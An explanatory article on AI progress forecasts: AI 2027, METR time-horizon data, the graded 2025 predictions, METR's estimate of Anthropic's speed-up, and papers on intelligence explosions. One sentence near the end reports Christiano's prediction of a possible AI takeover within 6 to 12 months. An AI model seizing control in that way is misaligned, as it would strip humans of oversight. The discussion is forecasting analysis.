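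The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 treated this as too high and used 25 instead, because two methods based on small surveys gave 26 and 24. Their agreement only weakly supports 25, since both methods include the same estimate, a factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one, and one of the surveys had only five respondents.

Critics also objected to the title. The LessWrong post *Comments on AI 2027* pointed out that the median forecasts for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. One of the scenario's authors replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for those who wrote the timelines forecast. Both statements can be true, because a forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year. But many readers probably thought the authors expected it to happen by 2027.

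### Time horizons since 2023

The first three figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The other two come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and METR's May 2026 update.

| Model | Date | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
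| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three months when measured from 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two estimates of the doubling time, 4 months from Kokotajlo and 4.5 months from Lifland.

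METR now warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. A model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon could both solve nearly everything in the test, so the measured difference between them would depend on a handful of very long tasks.

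Better tests wouldn't remove every problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added two other methods, one based on revenue and one, which they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The preferred method extrapolates the speed-up minus one. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, the next three doublings of that quantity would make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast.

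### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75 percent, but nearly half of those predictions are about compute.

The results varied a lot:

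- On SWE-bench Verified, the authors expected scores to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best model got 74.5, so scores rose by only about a fifth as much as they had predicted.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. A later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, says that revenue has since moved further ahead.
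- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had published. They had drawn that curve incorrectly.
- The speed-up of AI research was well behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which pushed the take-off back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

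By then they had become less confident in 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because its authors expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, after faster progress than they had expected, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Why METR's finding changed the comparison

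In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which contradicted the forecasters' main reason for expecting later dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined this estimate with METR's guess that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. They concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual events five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

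This can look wrong at first, because the scenario has a speed-up of 1.9 by the end of 2026. But the 1.9 refers only to software progress, while METR measured overall progress, which also depends on training compute. If software and compute each supplied half of the old pace and only software got faster, then

*1.7 = 0.5 + 0.5 × software speed-up*

so software progress is 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. That is clearly ahead of 1.9.

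To double overall progress, AI would have to speed up researchers' work even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that this doubling requires software progress to be 2 to 3 times as fast. Software progress depends on both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labor has to speed up by the square of the software figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Speed-ups of 1.7, 2.4 and 10 could therefore describe the same company, measured in different ways.

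The five-month lead depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If the value were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI's share were still 80 percent, software progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast as without AI, which is behind the scenario.

### Why progress can be both behind and ahead

The 65 percent figure and the five-month lead are compatible. The first covers 2025 and averages benchmarks, revenue, company valuations, compute and the effect of AI on research. The second covers mostly 2026 and uses only the effect of AI on progress at one company, the area where the scenario had looked worst.

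Progress can also be behind the scenario overall while currently moving faster than it. If progress ran at 65 percent of the scenario's pace for the last nine months of 2025, it began 2026 about three months behind. If it then ran 1.5 times as fast as the scenario, it would catch up around the middle of the year.

AI's effect on research is the more relevant measure for predicting a take-off, because the later milestones depend on it. A company's valuation could fall by half without making its models any worse at research. However, the grading used many public figures, while METR's estimate rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

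### Naam's comparison with real research tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with the work that researchers at OpenAI and Google actually give to AI. He argues that METR's benchmark and *AI 2027* greatly overestimate how long a task AI can handle in practice. OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success on its own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either would predict.

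OpenAI's published figures show the gap. In October its agents completed only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so their 80 percent horizon was presumably below two hours. The original model behind *AI 2027* predicts a horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026.

Lifland had expected some difference between benchmarks and real work. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real tasks but 10 years on an extrapolation of METR's tasks, a 20-fold difference. The gap in OpenAI's data is larger than that, even allowing for the two months left in the year. But OpenAI's figure leaves out any task that needed human help, however minor, so the two horizons don't measure exactly the same thing.

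Researchers may also have given agents harder work over time, in which case the success rate understates the improvement. Naam's data come mostly from OpenAI because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed, so the data can't directly refute METR's finding about Anthropic. But they weaken the assumption that a longer horizon on METR's tasks leads to a similar gain in real research.

Disagreement about what benchmark scores show can matter more than disagreement about how fast they will rise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect human-level AI later, without expecting slower gains on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability.

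### How fast progress would go after automation

A forecast of when AI will automate research doesn't determine how fast AI will progress afterwards. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's median was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers only when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, at 2047. These dates depend heavily on the definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. AI could automate AI research well before it was that good at law or management.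 Naam, though skeptical about take-off, acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden forecast only what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. They give about a 60 percent chance that AI would then make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time. The result depends on the initial speed-up, how quickly improvements get harder to find, and how far software can improve.

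Davidson and Houlden count years of progress at the recent pace, when companies were rapidly adding chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland count 118 years in which people work with a fixed supply of chips and make slower and slower progress. The *AI 2027* scenario is still faster than Davidson and Houlden consider likely, but comparing 118 years with ten overstates the difference.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has more prominent authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It discusses arrival and speed separately.

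Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. This assumes that time horizons keep growing at the recent rate and that success on METR's tasks carries over to research. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubled every four months would reach about 1,500 hours by June 2028, or nine months of full-time work. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach only about 190 hours.

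On speed, they estimate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. The calculation has three steps:

1. Software currently doubles in efficiency about every 4.5 months.
2. After full automation, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, because the extra AI researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.
3. Nine such doublings take about 17 months, and by then the pace is more than ten times what it was.

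The result depends mainly on the second step, which comes from a return to research of about 1.4, an average over three areas of AI research. At 1, the value that Cunningham and colleagues used, every doubling would take 4.5 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Chan and colleagues report that plausible values include numbers below 1 in two of the three areas. They also warn that historical estimates may be too high, because compute was growing at the same time and may account for some of the progress.

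The calculation also leaves out shortages of compute and data, so 1.5 years is the estimate if nothing else slowed progress. Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it is less independent of his own forecast than it might appear.

### Forecasts revised since METR's report

Lifland and colleagues published their update on November 10, five days after METR's report. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also use a looser definition than the original forecast. A company reaches the milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

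Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. A doubled pace doesn't establish that it will.

thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. This is striking because Christiano argued for slow take-off in 2018. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

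METR's result surprised many researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. The forecasters had good reason to revise their forecasts, but they were all reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Lifland and Kokotajlo's group has also moved its dates by years in both directions within twelve months, usually because of a few months of new data. The 2027 date could look too early again if the next measurement of Anthropic's progress is closer to 1.3 than to 2.
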